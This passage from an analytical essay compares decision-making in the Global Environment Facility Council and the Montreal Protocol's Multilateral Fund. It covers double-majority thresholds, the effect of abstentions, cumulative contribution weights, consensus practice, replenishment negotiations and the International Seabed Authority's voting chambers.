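In a review of the funding period that ended in June 2026, GEF (2026) counted 29 contributing participants. If all 29 support a proposal, they still need 83 of the other 157 countries (53 percent) to reach the required 112. Some contributors also receive GEF money, including India and South Africa, which both made payments in late 2025, so the 29 do not correspond exactly to the donors' side.

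The protection weakens if the donors' side is larger. If that side had 49 countries, as many as the ozone treaty has outside the Article 5 group, it would need the support of only 63 of the other 137, or 46 percent. A decision could then pass even if most of those 137 countries did not support it.

If donors make up a share *d* of all participants and all vote in favour, they need the votes of a share (0.6 − *d*) / (1 − *d*) of the remaining countries. This share is one-half when donors are a fifth of the participants, and more than half when they are fewer. If some donors vote against the proposal, its supporters need still more of the other countries.

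The threshold matters as much as the number of donors. The next table applies the thresholds governments discussed in 1993 to today's 186 participants, assuming all 29 contributors vote in favour.

| Threshold | Countries needed | Needed from the other 157 | Share of contributions that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 94 | 65 (41%) | 50% or more |
| 60% | 112 | 83 (53%) | More than 40% |
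| 75% | 140 | 111 (71%) | More than 25% |

The simple majority that the Group of 77 wanted would have made it harder for large donors to block decisions, but it would also have let contributors pass a decision with the support of only 41 percent of the other countries. The higher threshold that donors wanted made it easier for both sides to block decisions.

Recipients face the opposite problem when they want to pass a decision. The 157 countries outside the group of 29 could win the count by countries, which takes 112 votes, without the 29. But they would still need the support of donors that had provided most of the money.

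### Abstention and absence count as refusal

The GEF measures support against all participants and all contributions, including those of countries that do not vote. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no. At meetings of the ozone treaty's parties, by contrast, abstentions make a proposal easier to pass.

Suppose 100 countries support a proposal, 20 oppose it and 66 do not vote. The proposal fails at the GEF because it needs the support of 112 countries, however much its supporters have contributed. It would pass under the ozone treaty's rule, with 83 percent of the votes cast, provided that most of the voting countries in each group support it.

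This makes it easier for a GEF participant to stop a decision discreetly. A large donor can abstain, perhaps to avoid offending a recipient government, without losing its power to block. Countries that stay away out of indifference also make proposals harder to pass. If 40 countries do not vote, a proposal needs 112 of the remaining 146, or 77 percent.

A vacant seat could have the same effect. The Council's rules of procedure, as published by GEF (2024), allow a member to remain in office if the constituency cannot agree on a successor. If neither the member nor the alternate is available, the seat stays empty until the countries agree. Nobody could then cast the constituency's votes, so they would all count against any proposal. The rules provide for mediation and require a double weighted majority to choose a member, unless the constituency has decided otherwise. They do not specify how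 to count contributions in a constituency where no country has made any.

### Why a donor that stops paying keeps its votes

The money count uses everything a country has contributed since the pilot began, including payments to the pilot's trust fund, payments in every later round, and the grant value of separate financing donors provided alongside the pilot. The last category mattered to the United States, which had declined to pay into the pilot's core fund and instead financed projects through its own aid agency.

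Separate spending since then does not appear to count, because the Instrument counts parallel financing only up to the start of the new trust fund. Soon after the Geneva meeting, France set up a French Global Environment Facility under its own control and described it as part of its membership of the GEF, but this facility should not have added to France's votes.

Because contributions are counted cumulatively, a donor that stops paying loses its influence slowly. By September 2025 donors had pledged the equivalent of $24.9 billion in total, excluding separate financing for the pilot. They have since made initial pledges of $3.9 billion for the ninth funding round, according to *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism*, an article from the environmental research institute IISD.

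The table describes a hypothetical donor that provided 15 percent of the $24.9 billion and then paid nothing more. It assumes that the other donors provide $3.9 billion in every round and ignores changes in exchange rates.

| Time | Total contributions | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ninth round | $24.9 billion | 15.0% |
| After the ninth round | $28.8 billion | 13.0% |
| After the tenth | $32.7 billion | 11.4% |
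| After the eleventh | $36.6 billion | 10.2% |

At four years per round, the donor would still have two-thirds of its original share after 12 years and half after about 25 years. A government could therefore withhold its money to press for changes and still vote with nearly its full weight.

By contrast, a new donor that provided $1 billion of the $3.9 billion would supply about a quarter of the new money but have only 3.5 percent of the votes by contribution. For any donor, an extra $100 million adds at most about a third of a percentage point to its share of those votes. This weakens the incentive that had persuaded developing countries to accept votes by contribution, although donors keep the votes they earn.

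A group of donors close to the 40 percent threshold can lose its veto much sooner. If donors with a combined 45 percent of contributions stopped paying and the others still raised $3.9 billion, their share would fall to 39 percent after one round.

The Instrument refers to "actual" contributions, which suggests that a pledge earns no votes until the donor pays it. This makes little difference in practice, because overdue payments in September 2025 came to about $240 million, or 1 percent of all pledges.

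### The two rules side by side

| | Ozone fund's Executive Committee | GEF Council |
|---|---|---|
| Electorate | Two groups of seven members | All participating countries together |
| Weight of a donor's vote | Equal to any other member's | Depends on all its past contributions |
| Support needed | Two-thirds of votes cast, and a majority in each group | 60% of all participants and 60% of all contributions |
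| Effect of an abstention | Usually lowers the number of votes needed | Same as a vote against |
| Who can block if everyone votes | Any five members, or four from one group | Any 75 countries, or donors with more than 40% of contributions |

The largest donors have more power at the GEF than in the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee. On the 1994 pledges alone, the United States needed only Japan to block a GEF decision, whereas it needs at least three allies to block one in the Executive Committee.

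Small donors are better off under the ozone rule than under the GEF's, because 25 countries outside the Article 5 group can block a decision of the treaty's parties however little they pay. If the same 25 countries provided 10 percent of the GEF's money, they would fall far short of a blocking minority, whether measured by number of countries or by contributions.

The ozone rule protects recipients whatever their number, but how much a country's vote counts depends on its group. The GEF classifies countries when it allocates seats and grants, but a country's classification makes no difference in a formal vote. The classification can also change with the purpose. The members for eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union represent recipient constituencies, but the Council treats them as non-recipients when it chooses an elected co-chair.

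### How a formal vote works

The Council must first try to reach consensus, and the person chairing the discussion judges whether it has succeeded. If "all practicable efforts" fail on a matter of substance, any member may require a formal vote without a seconder, but the vote does not take place immediately.

The Council distributes the motion in writing to all members and normally votes on it at its next meeting. It holds regular meetings twice a year, usually in June and December, so members have about six months to consult their governments and look for a compromise. If the matter is urgent, the chief executive and the elected co-chair can call a special meeting, usually with at least four weeks' notice.

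Members vote by roll-call in alphabetical order, starting with a name the chair draws by lot. Each member reports a yes, a no, an abstention or non-participation for every country in their constituency, and the summary of the meeting records the votes. Members may explain their votes before or after the roll-call. The Council votes on any amendments before the original proposal, starting with the one that differs most from it.

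The elected co-chair, who now serves for a year, must be neutral and does not vote. An alternate acts for the co-chair's constituency instead, so its countries keep their votes.

Between meetings, the chief executive can send members a proposed decision and give them at least two weeks to respond. It passes if nobody objects, but a decision with financial implications also needs replies from two-thirds of the members. A single objection puts the proposal on the agenda of the next meeting. The Council can apparently vote on it at that meeting, since members have already received the text.

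The Instrument also lets four Council members have an individual project brought before the Council if they believe it breaks the GEF's rules or policies. The project can then go ahead only if the Council finds that it complies. During the negotiations, the United States had wanted participants to be able to stop a project after the Council had approved the programme that contained it, while most other developed countries feared political interference in day-to-day work.

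A double weighted majority cannot amend the Instrument, which established that voting rule. Only the Assembly can do that, on the Council's recommendation, and it decides by consensus, with no provision for a formal vote. The World Bank, UNDP and UNEP must then also adopt the amendment.

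## Since 1991: How the two bodies reach decisions in practice

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee and the GEF Council decide by consensus, and neither is known to have held a formal vote. Members still disagree, postpone decisions and sometimes put their opposition on record.

### The record

The best evidence on how the ozone fund makes decisions comes from its secretariat. In *Funding for Good*, Birmpili (2023) stated that the Executive Committee's decisions had "always been adopted by consensus". The statement dates from May 2023, so it covers the Committee's first 91 meetings but not the seven held since, the latest in June 2026 (Multilateral Fund, *Past Executive Committee Meetings*). Jakobeit found in 2004 that consensus was the rule on the Committee, and that both sides' early worries about the voting system had become largely irrelevant once it began work.

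Jakobeit also found that the GEF had held no votes since 1994. Five years later, Pérez del Castillo (2009) wrote in *Governance of the GEF*, an evaluation for the GEF's evaluation office, that the Council "has never resorted to voting". The office's next study of the subject, *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (GEF IEO 2018), also described decision-making by consensus.

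Under GEF rules, a formal vote would appear in the official meeting summary. The June 2026 summary (GEF, 2026) records no formal vote, although one large donor openly opposed several of the decisions.

### Choosing a chief executive

Choosing a chief executive is a hard test for consensus because members cannot compromise between two candidates. Even so, the Council unanimously appointed Monique Barbut in June 2006, according to GEF's *Chief Executive Officer and Chairperson*, and Naoko Ishii in 2012, according to Infrastructure News' *New CEO and chairperson for the GEF*. Both appointments may have been contested before the final decision, and neither account explains how the other candidates dropped out.

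The 2020 selection shows that such a contest can take place inside a selection committee. The committee searched for ten months, shortlisted three candidates and picked Carlos Manuel Rodríguez, Costa Rica's environment minister. The Council then adopted the committee's choice without comment, according to IISD's *Summary of the 58th Meeting of the Global Environment Facility Council* (2020). Any count of preferences probably took place in the committee.

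Rodríguez stepped down in December 2025. The Council planned to hold a closed online meeting on 30 and 31 July 2026, where it would interview the three finalists to succeed him and choose one. In August GEF named Diego Mesa Puyo, a former Colombian energy minister, without explaining how the Council had chosen him.

An informal poll is plausible, because the members had two days to narrow three names to one. A formal vote is less likely, because it would normally have required a written motion at the previous meeting, and the June summary includes no motion naming a candidate.

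### Objecting without demanding a vote

At the June 2026 meeting, in Samarkand, the Council approved 16 projects. The United States refused to join the decision on seven of them, which accounted for about $70 million of the $138 million in project funding. It opposed projects in Sudan, Eritrea and Zimbabwe under its policies on aid to those countries, citing human rights abuses in the first two cases. For the other four, which included projects in Togo, Niue and the host country, Uzbekistan, it cited its "America First foreign policy". It also stayed out of the consensus on the evaluation office's $8.2 million budget, which the Council approved as well.

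A GEF decision can therefore count as consensus even if a member opposes it on the record, as long as the member does not require a vote. GEF IEO's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* defines consensus more strictly, as meaning that "no members object to the final outcome".

The United States may have gone no further partly because of the voting rule. If its share of contributions is still close to what it pledged in 1994, it could not block a decision without other large donors. It could, however, have delayed the projects on its own by demanding a formal vote, which would normally have held them up until the next regular meeting, in January 2027.

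Members can also pursue an objection after approval. For six of the 16 projects, including those in Sudan, Eritrea and Uzbekistan, the Council asked to see the draft final documents. Members then had four weeks to raise concerns with the chief executive, who must endorse a project before it can go ahead.

China was in a weaker position than the United States when it objected in 2020 to a wildlife project in Bhutan, with which it has a border dispute. IISD reported that Gustavo Fonseca of the GEF secretariat confirmed to the Council that the project would not involve the disputed area, and did not mention a vote.

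That assurance was the only visible concession. Fonseca had presented a package of 68 projects and programmes worth $645.4 million, and the Council agreed to a package of the same size and value, so China evidently did not get the project removed. To block the project in a formal vote, China would have needed support from dozens of other countries or a group of large donors.

Other disagreements at that meeting ended in postponement. Some members were ready to adopt a strategy for working with private companies, but others still had concerns. The Council set up a working group and requested a revised text for its December meeting. The members who were ready accepted a six-month wait, about as long as a formal vote would have taken.

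### A dispute over costs in the ozone committee

In the ozone fund, donors and recipients have directly opposed interests when the Executive Committee decides which costs the fund will pay. For example, many factories had adopted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) because they do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs. When the treaty's parties turned to phasing out HCFCs as well, they told the Committee to change its rules on factories that had opened after 1995, the fund's existing cut-off, and on factories that needed a "second conversion" because they had already switched from CFCs to HCFCs. Paying for both would benefit recipients at the donors' expense.

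The Committee took so long that in 2009 the parties called on it to finish the guidelines "as a matter of urgency", according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The parties listed points for the Committee to consider but left its 14 members to work out the terms. It is unclear which side conceded more.

If Birmpili's statement is correct, the Committee did not use a vote to end the delay. A vote would have helped only if one side was already divided, because a united side could have blocked any proposal.

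The parties also put pressure on the Committee by setting a deadline for its work on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to a list of instructions from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the Committee had to write funding guidelines, including limits on the cost of each reduction, within one year of a treaty amendment on HFCs. Such a deadline makes delay more embarrassing for both sides, but both keep their veto.

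### What members told the evaluators

Pérez del Castillo's 2009 evaluation is the most detailed account of how GEF members regard the Council. It drew on interviews with 31 of the 32 Council members, four alternates and representatives of 30 countries that did not sit at Council meetings. Pérez del Castillo also attended the June 2009 meeting and compared the GEF with 17 other intergovernmental organisations (though the evaluation's list names 18), including the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. A questionnaire sent to every member country had a response rate of only 11 percent, so the findings rest mainly on the interviews.

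Seventy-six percent of those interviewed considered the Council's membership geographically balanced, though Pérez del Castillo cautioned that this did not mean a balance of power. Sixty-seven percent saw a high level of trust among Council members, and 61 percent thought the GEF could reconcile different national interests. This trust may help explain why nobody calls for a vote, though 15 years without votes may also have helped build it.

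Recipient countries were much less happy with their constituencies. Seventy-four percent were dissatisfied with how the constituencies were composed and run, as were 87 percent of those without a seat on the Council. They complained that meetings were sporadic, that they received little information and that their representatives ignored their needs.

Constituency size was part of the problem. One Council member represented 16 Caribbean countries and another represented 14 Pacific island states, while ten constituencies, mostly those of the largest donors, had one country each. In many shared constituencies, the country with the most votes kept the seat permanently. The GEF gave constituencies $2,000 for meetings, which members considered too little.

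Weak representation matters more when the Council decides by consensus, because a formal vote would record each country's position separately. Under consensus, a country that disagrees with its representative may send an observer, but it depends on the representative to mention its objection. The GEF's count by countries was supposed to protect small states, but those in large constituencies lose much of that protection if the Council never holds a formal vote.

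Only 58 percent of Council members from recipient countries said that the official summary of decisions adequately covered their remarks.

The 2018 evaluation, by the Canadian consultancy Universalia, reached similar conclusions. Universalia interviewed 87 people and received 123 survey responses, about a third of those it had sought. Seventy-three percent of respondents said the GEF was effectively governed overall, and the evaluators found trust, goodwill and a sense of common purpose on the Council. But concerns remained about representation, efficiency, accountability and transparency, and about whether the Council's chair was independent enough. The evaluators also said that the GEF's founding Instrument no longer accurately described how the partnership worked.

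Both studies measured opinion, mostly among people who took part in the GEF's work. They are good evidence that members accepted the system, but weaker evidence of what would have happened under another voting rule.

### How an unused vote could matter

A voting rule can affect bargaining even if it is never used. Ngaire Woods (1999), in *Good Governance in International Organizations*, wrote that a GEF meeting reaches consensus when "an informal tally of would-be votes" shows the necessary majority. On this view, the chair estimates from the discussion who would win a vote. Members do the same, and those who expect to lose settle for a small concession or a note in the record.

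Woods attributed the general point to officials in international agencies, who said that voting structures affected influence throughout their organisations. But the permanent GEF was then only five years old, and Woods gave no example of a Council decision that had depended on such a tally.

A precise tally would also be difficult. The chair would need to know how many countries each speaker represented, whether those countries agreed with one another, and how much each country had contributed since 1991. A rough estimate is easier, especially if the objector is clearly isolated. A tally would be simple in the ozone committee, which has 14 equal votes in two groups.

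The American and Chinese objections fit Woods's account, since neither country could have blocked a decision alone and neither stopped one. The earlier adoption of the Resource Allocation Framework, a system for dividing GEF money among countries, fits less well. In 2009 Pérez del Castillo heard that a minority of members had pushed the framework through without proper discussion in the Council. If that is accurate, a count of countries did not protect the majority.

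Woods thought consensus could do harm too. In the UN Security Council and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, it had moved bargaining into private meetings that favoured powerful states with large staffs. Absent governments had no part in the decision, and there was often no record of who had argued for what.

### Other explanations

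Habit could explain much of the record of avoiding votes. The GATT gave every member one vote and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes by money, yet both preferred consensus. The double majority is therefore probably not the main reason the GEF avoids voting, though it could still influence what members agree to. According to Jakobeit, the GEF's first leaders liked to cite John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1943 that the planned IMF would soon break down if it voted on everything.

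Jakobeit put more weight on procedure, which Woods had called "rather cumbersome". The GEF's usual wait of about six months gives members a reason to compromise, especially if they want money for a project. But the 2020 decision on the private-sector strategy shows that the Council sometimes accepts the same delay without a vote. The wait also cannot explain the ozone committee's record, because it comes from the GEF's own rules.

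Decisions also depend on the chair's discretion. The IMF's board decided in 1946 that its chair should identify the "sense of the meeting" as an alternative to formal votes, according to the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings*. The Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007) criticised this as a subjective judgement. Pérez del Castillo found that GEF chairs had similar latitude and might take consensus to mean anything from unanimity to a simple majority.

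GEF chairs have less freedom than this suggests, because the Council approves the text of its decisions before each meeting ends, and members who disagree can say so then. Chairs can also influence decisions earlier, through the agenda. GEF (2021) describes a trial in which Mette Møglestue, the Council member for Denmark, Norway, Latvia and Lithuania, served as elected chair for a full year and helped to draft the agenda, allocate time and review the summary. The power to declare that consensus has failed matters to governments. They fought over it in the Green Climate Fund, where Third World Network reported a proposal to give it to the co-chairs.

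Donors may not need votes to shape the Council's decisions. Seventy-four percent of those interviewed in 2009 thought that the funding negotiations among donors largely determined the Council's objectives and priorities. Pérez del Castillo described recipients as resigned to this and unwilling to challenge it openly, but also thought that the donors' weighted votes had a large influence even without a formal count. The explanations based on funding negotiations and on weighted votes therefore overlap.

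Preparation also favors the donors. GEF and World Bank staff told Jakobeit that some Council members from developing countries lacked the expertise, support or interest to argue their case effectively. The Council meets twice a year, and by the time a proposal reaches it, other people have often defined the problem and ruled out some options.

These explanations can all be partly true. The table lists evidence that would help to separate them.

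| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Members estimate the likely vote | Objectors who could block a decision win concessions, while others usually get only a note in the record |
| Habit | Decisions stay much the same after a body changes its voting rule |
| Cumbersome procedure | Members say they dropped plans for a vote because of the delay, or begin to vote once the procedure is quicker |
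| Chair's discretion | Different chairs treat similar objections differently |
| Donor influence outside the vote | Donors' proposals pass unchanged despite objections from enough recipients to block them |

Minutes of informal consultations would be more useful for studying how the two bodies reach decisions than official summaries, which mostly list agreed texts. Interviews with former chairs could also show whether they counted likely votes by country and by contribution, or waited until nobody was still willing to object.

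The International Fund for Agricultural Development offers another possible test. In 1997 it replaced its equal division of votes among three groups with a system based partly on membership and largely on contributions. If its consensus decisions then moved toward the wishes of the largest contributors, that would support Woods's argument. The evidence would be inconclusive, however, because developed countries had already become the main donors and demanded more influence before the rule changed, and they might have gained it under the old rule as well.

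## Since 1991: Who decides how much money there is

The ozone fund's Executive Committee and the GEF Council can vote on how to spend the money donors provide, but neither can vote to make a government pay. Governments settle the size of each fund in a separate negotiation called a replenishment, held every three years for the ozone fund and every four for the GEF.

The ozone treaty's parties agree on a total after experts estimate how much is needed. They divide the new contributions among countries outside the Article 5 group according to the UN scale of assessments, the formula by which states share the UN's costs. Article 5 parties, including China and Kuwait, owe nothing, though the treaty encourages them to contribute. Each GEF donor decides how much to pledge, and the donors negotiate the fund's priorities at the same time.

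| Step | Ozone fund | GEF |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the round | All parties commission an expert study | The Council asks the World Bank, as trustee, to start talks |
| Estimating need | An expert panel publishes a range, which any party can question | Contributors assess needs and review the GEF's performance |
| Negotiating | All parties | Contributors, with recipients and others as observers |
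| Setting each donor's share | UN scale of assessments | Each donor's own decision |
| Approving the result | Meeting of the parties | The Council endorses it and the World Bank adopts it |

### How the ozone parties agree on a total

The parties began the latest round in Nairobi in November 2025, when they asked the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to estimate what developing countries would need for 2027–2029 (*Decision XXXVII/6*, Ozone Secretariat).

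The instructions for such a study can affect its result. As the parties had asked, the panel measured the required cuts in chemicals from each country's official baseline, not from its actual consumption. If a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes and must come down to 90, but already uses only 80, this method still includes the cost of cutting ten tonnes, although the country already complies.

The panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (TEAP, 2026) put the need at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. All parties could question the experts at a meeting in Bangkok in July, which observers from industry, universities and civil society also attended. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) describes a clear division between donors and recipients.

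Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption and past spending. The US delegation called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and Australia said the previous round had provided far more than recipients needed. Japan questioned the assumption that all 19 Article 5 parties still outside the treaty's 2016 amendment on HFCs would join it. The panel conceded that this assumption was optimistic.

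China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the total to match the needs the panel had identified. Others thought the estimate was incomplete. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia asked for it to cover every aspect of compliance, including digital tools, for which the panel had no costing method. Cuba pointed out that countries using small amounts of the chemicals still have fixed costs, such as training and administration.

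A smaller negotiating group, with co-chairs from the Netherlands and the Maldives, drew up requests for further analysis. The panel then lowered its range slightly, to $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million after talks that ran into the early hours of the final Saturday. That sum is 57 percent of the panel's lowest figure and 41 percent of its highest.

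### New money and leftover money

Only $360 million of the $695 million comes from new contributions. The other $335 million is unspent money from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

For 2021–2023 the parties had agreed on $540 million, including $475 million in new contributions. The new contributions for 2027–2029 are 24 percent lower, and are below even the $455 million that the parties approved in 1994, before adjusting for inflation. These earlier figures come from *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which argues for a larger fund.

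The 2024–2026 round went much better for recipients. The panel estimated that they needed at least $1 billion, and the parties agreed on just under that amount, the largest total in the fund's history.

New Zealand and the United States complained in Bangkok that overestimates lead to large surpluses. Donors can cite the leftover $335 million, about a third of the 2024–2026 total, as evidence that the last round was too generous, but a surplus can have other causes. Before the 2024–2026 round, Dreyfus and colleagues expected about $300 million to be left over, partly because the pandemic had delayed projects and partly because of a revised agreement with China. The Executive Committee had reduced previously agreed funding by $252.7 million after scientists detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical.

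The Committee can withhold money from a recipient, as it did with that reduction, but it cannot add to what donors provide.

The Ozone Secretariat described the new package as adequate. Many delegates disagreed, saying it did not reflect what countries would need over the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

Some of the cost may move to later years, since the panel said its method allowed for flexibility between periods. By its lowest estimate, the shortfall is $535 million. The panel already expects countries to need at least $1.1 billion in 2030–2032, so postponing all the unfunded work would raise that figure to more than $1.6 billion.

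### Why a veto helps donors more than recipients

If consensus fails, separate majorities of donors and recipients must approve the ozone fund's total, which prevents donors from imposing a low figure or recipients a high one.

The parties have apparently never voted on a budget. In July 2026, when two countries wanted the same seat on another of the treaty's committees, the head of the Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote would be the first under the protocol. The parties instead filled the seat by acclamation.

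Donors and recipients have equal vetoes, but the veto is worth more to donors because, as with the coffee quotas, its value depends on what happens if no decision passes. Without a replenishment, donors keep their money and recipients have only what is left in the fund. Article 5 parties could have rejected the $695 million, but that would have made sense only if they had reason to expect a better offer later.

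Developing countries' main leverage over donors is the treaty's acknowledgement that their ability to comply depends on financial help. A donor that wants less use of HFCs therefore has a reason to pay. A threat not to comply is stronger from a large producer than from a small island state, whose consumption hardly affects the global total.

The parties could also adopt a budget by vote over some donors' objections, but those donors might not pay their shares. UNEP's 1990 draft gave the United States a 25 percent share. A donor with that share of the latest budget, $360 million, would owe $90 million over three years. If it refused to pay, the other parties would have to make up the difference or accept a smaller fund.

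### How GEF donors pledge

The GEF's latest round, GEF-9, covers July 2026 to June 2030. The Council asked the World Bank to open the talks in December 2024. Participants held a planning meeting in February 2025 and four negotiating meetings between May 2025 and April 2026.

Contributing countries conduct the negotiations. According to the GEF, the observers include five representatives of non-donor recipient countries: one each for Africa, Asia, Latin America, the small island states, and eastern Europe and central Asia. Observers also represent the private sector, the GEF's Indigenous advisory group, two non-governmental organisations, other climate funds, the treaties that the GEF serves and the agencies that carry out its projects.

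In April 2026 the donors announced initial pledges of $3.9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion in the previous round, GEF-8. The first four rounds had each raised between $2.75 billion and $3.13 billion, and the next three between $4.1 billion and $4.43 billion.

Further pledges have since narrowed the gap. By late October, after pledges from Spain and Uzbekistan, the total was close to $4.4 billion, according to the GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. In November, Denmark pledged 800 million kroner and South Korea 4.5 million SDR, bringing the total to more than $4.5 billion by the GEF's count. That is still about 15 percent less than in GEF-8.

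The GEF has no scale of assessments setting how much each donor should pledge, so a government can reduce its pledge without breaking an agreed formula. Other governments cannot vote to restore it.

Donors can also pay their pledges late. By June 2026 the GEF had committed 97 percent of the money for GEF-8. Its interim chief executive, Claude Gascon, said that donors had pledged the remaining 3 percent but the trust fund had not yet received it. Three percent of the $5.3 billion total would be about $160 million.

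### How priorities come with the pledges

GEF donors negotiate a plan for the money along with its amount. The GEF-9 package contains an investment strategy, policy recommendations and a model for dividing money among countries. It includes these targets:

- 35 percent of resources for the least developed countries and small island states
- 20 percent for Indigenous peoples and local communities
- 25 percent for projects that attract private capital.

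The last target is described as aspirational. When the GEF announced the initial pledges, Niels Annen, a German state secretary, said that Germany's priorities, including private finance and stable funding for the most vulnerable countries, were "very well reflected" in the plan.

The Council considered the package on 31 May 2026, the first day of its meeting in Samarkand. Several members were disappointed by the smaller total, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Eighth GEF Assembly and 71st Meeting of the GEF Council* (2026), but the Council endorsed the plan and asked for it to be sent to the World Bank.

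Recipient countries could in theory have blocked that endorsement, since any 75 participants can stop a GEF decision. But blocking it would have put the new money at risk, and the donors could have responded by pledging less.

Most of Pérez del Castillo's interviewees thought the donors' negotiations largely shaped the Council's priorities. In June 2009 the Council decided to admit four recipient representatives and two from civil society to future replenishment meetings. Pérez del Castillo thought this partly remedied the meetings' "democratic deficit".

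Recipients have since gained one more place, but their representatives are still observers. Five people speak for most of the 157 participants that did not contribute to GEF-8. The meetings are primarily for contributors, so a recipient that becomes a donor, as Uzbekistan has, may gain a stronger position in the next round.

### The case for donor control, and the reply

Donors argue that governments will provide large sums only if they have some control over how others spend the money. The money comes from taxpayers, and ministers have to justify it at home. If a fund ignored its donors' priorities, the donors could move their money to their own aid agencies, where recipients would have no vote.

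Donors also told Pérez del Castillo that the Council does more than rubber-stamp their plans. The June 2026 meeting offers some support for this. Members objected to parts of a procedure for admitting new agencies to carry out GEF projects, and the secretariat rewrote it. The new version gave more weight to how well the agencies would complement one another and to environmental problems other than climate change.

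The Council had less effect on the formula for dividing money among countries. The secretariat said the formula reflected the replenishment talks. One member noted that it would give the least developed countries and small island states about 43 percent of the allocations, although the agreed target was 35 percent. After consultations, the secretariat added a sentence calling the 43 percent preliminary, and the Council approved the formula. Members could revise the rules for carrying out the plan, but the donors had already settled its size and main aims.

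Recipients can reply that this money is not ordinary aid. The GEF was set up to pay the extra cost of projects that benefit the whole world, including the donors. The ozone fund covers the cost of obligations that developing countries accepted partly because they were promised help. Recipients can therefore argue that the states doing the work should have a say in how much it costs and which work comes first. Several Council members made a related point in Samarkand, insisting that countries should own and direct the projects on their territory.

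The reply is strongest for the ozone fund, because the treaty sets deadlines for each chemical and experts can estimate the cost of meeting them. The GEF serves several treaties with broader aims, such as protecting biodiversity. Meeting those aims would cost far more than any likely replenishment, so somebody has to choose among them, and an estimate of need does not determine who should choose.

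### Earmarks as a substitute for votes

A donor that cannot control a fund by voting may try to earmark its contribution, which means restricting it to a particular purpose. A country that has provided 10 percent of the GEF's money cannot block a decision alone. But if it could restrict its next $100 million to forests, it would decide how that money was used without winning a vote.

An earmark can have less effect than it appears to. Suppose a council plans to spend $300 million of a $1 billion fund on forests, and a donor restricts $100 million of its contribution to forests. The council can count the restricted money toward the $300 million and leave its plan unchanged. The earmark affects total spending on forests only if it exceeds what the council would have spent anyway, or if other donors change their contributions in response.

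Donors to the ozone fund can provide up to 20 percent of their contribution through projects run by their own aid agencies, such as Germany's GIZ or Japan's JICA. This gives them more influence over how that share is used, while the rest goes into the common pool.

The GEF also manages several smaller funds with narrower purposes. In November 2026, Belgium pledged €50 million and Germany €18 million to the GEF's two funds for adapting to climate change. A government that cares most about adaptation can contribute to those funds without having to persuade the Council to shift money from the main trust fund.

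Private donors can influence spending without a vote. In Samarkand, the Rob Walton Foundation announced that it would match up to $50 million of GEF money for protected areas in Africa identified by a conservation partnership. A GEF dollar spent in those areas would bring in another dollar, which gives the GEF a reason to choose them over others.

In a pooled fund, by contrast, donors help pay for projects they oppose. They can put their objections on record (as the United States did in Samarkand), look for allies to block the projects, or give less in the next round.

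### What the GEF's new working group could change

The GEF has set up a working group on "the evolution of the GEF architecture, oversight, and donor base". Council members stressed its importance on 31 May 2026 while discussing the smaller replenishment.

A wider donor base could mean more contributions from middle-income countries, or more private money. The present voting rule counts all past contributions, so new government donors gain little influence at first. The working group could propose giving more weight to recent payments, which would help new donors and reduce the influence of those that had stopped paying. This change would also make it easier for a large donor to use a threat to withdraw as leverage, since the others would have to replace its money quickly or accept a smaller fund.

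Such a change would require amending the Instrument, as would giving private donors votes or changing the number of Council seats. Any government that expected to lose votes could object in the Assembly, which normally meets every four years and last met in June 2026. The Council can make smaller changes sooner, such as to how it supervises the agencies or to the number of recipient representatives at replenishment meetings, as it did in 2009.

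## 1994–2026: Double majorities proposed or adopted elsewhere

Since 1994, governments have given separate groups of states a veto in two other bodies, the International Seabed Authority and the Green Climate Fund. They did not take up proposals for double majorities at the World Bank and the IMF.

### Four chambers in the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for it, but the United States and most other industrialised countries rejected the convention's mining rules, partly because developing countries could outvote them. By November 1993 the convention had received the 60 ratifications required for it to take effect a year later, nearly all from developing countries. The Authority was about to start work without most of the states that had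 the money and technology to mine the seabed.

In July 1994 the two sides agreed to revise the mining rules, including the way the Authority's 36-member Council votes. The Council seeks consensus first. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority of any one "chamber" opposes it. The chambers are:

- four major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed
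- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the same minerals
- the developing countries among the other 24 members.

*Bridging the democratic deficit*, a paper by Chowla, Oatham and Wren on voting at the IMF, describes this rule as requiring the approval of four groups. The 1994 agreement requires less, because a chamber can stop a decision only by opposing it. A proposal can still pass if two investors vote for it and two vote against. In the ozone fund's Executive Committee, an even split in one group defeats a proposal, because each group must have a majority in favour.

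The chambers still make blocking much easier. If all 36 members vote, preventing a two-thirds majority takes 13 of them, but three members of a four-member chamber can block a decision on their own.

The agreement also offered the United States a seat among the consumers by reserving one for the country with the largest economy when the convention came into force. The United States would have needed the support of two of the other three consumers to block an ordinary decision. It would have had a veto of its own over financial decisions, because the Council makes these on the recommendation of a Finance Committee that works by consensus. The committee must include the five largest contributors for as long as the Authority depends on its members' payments.

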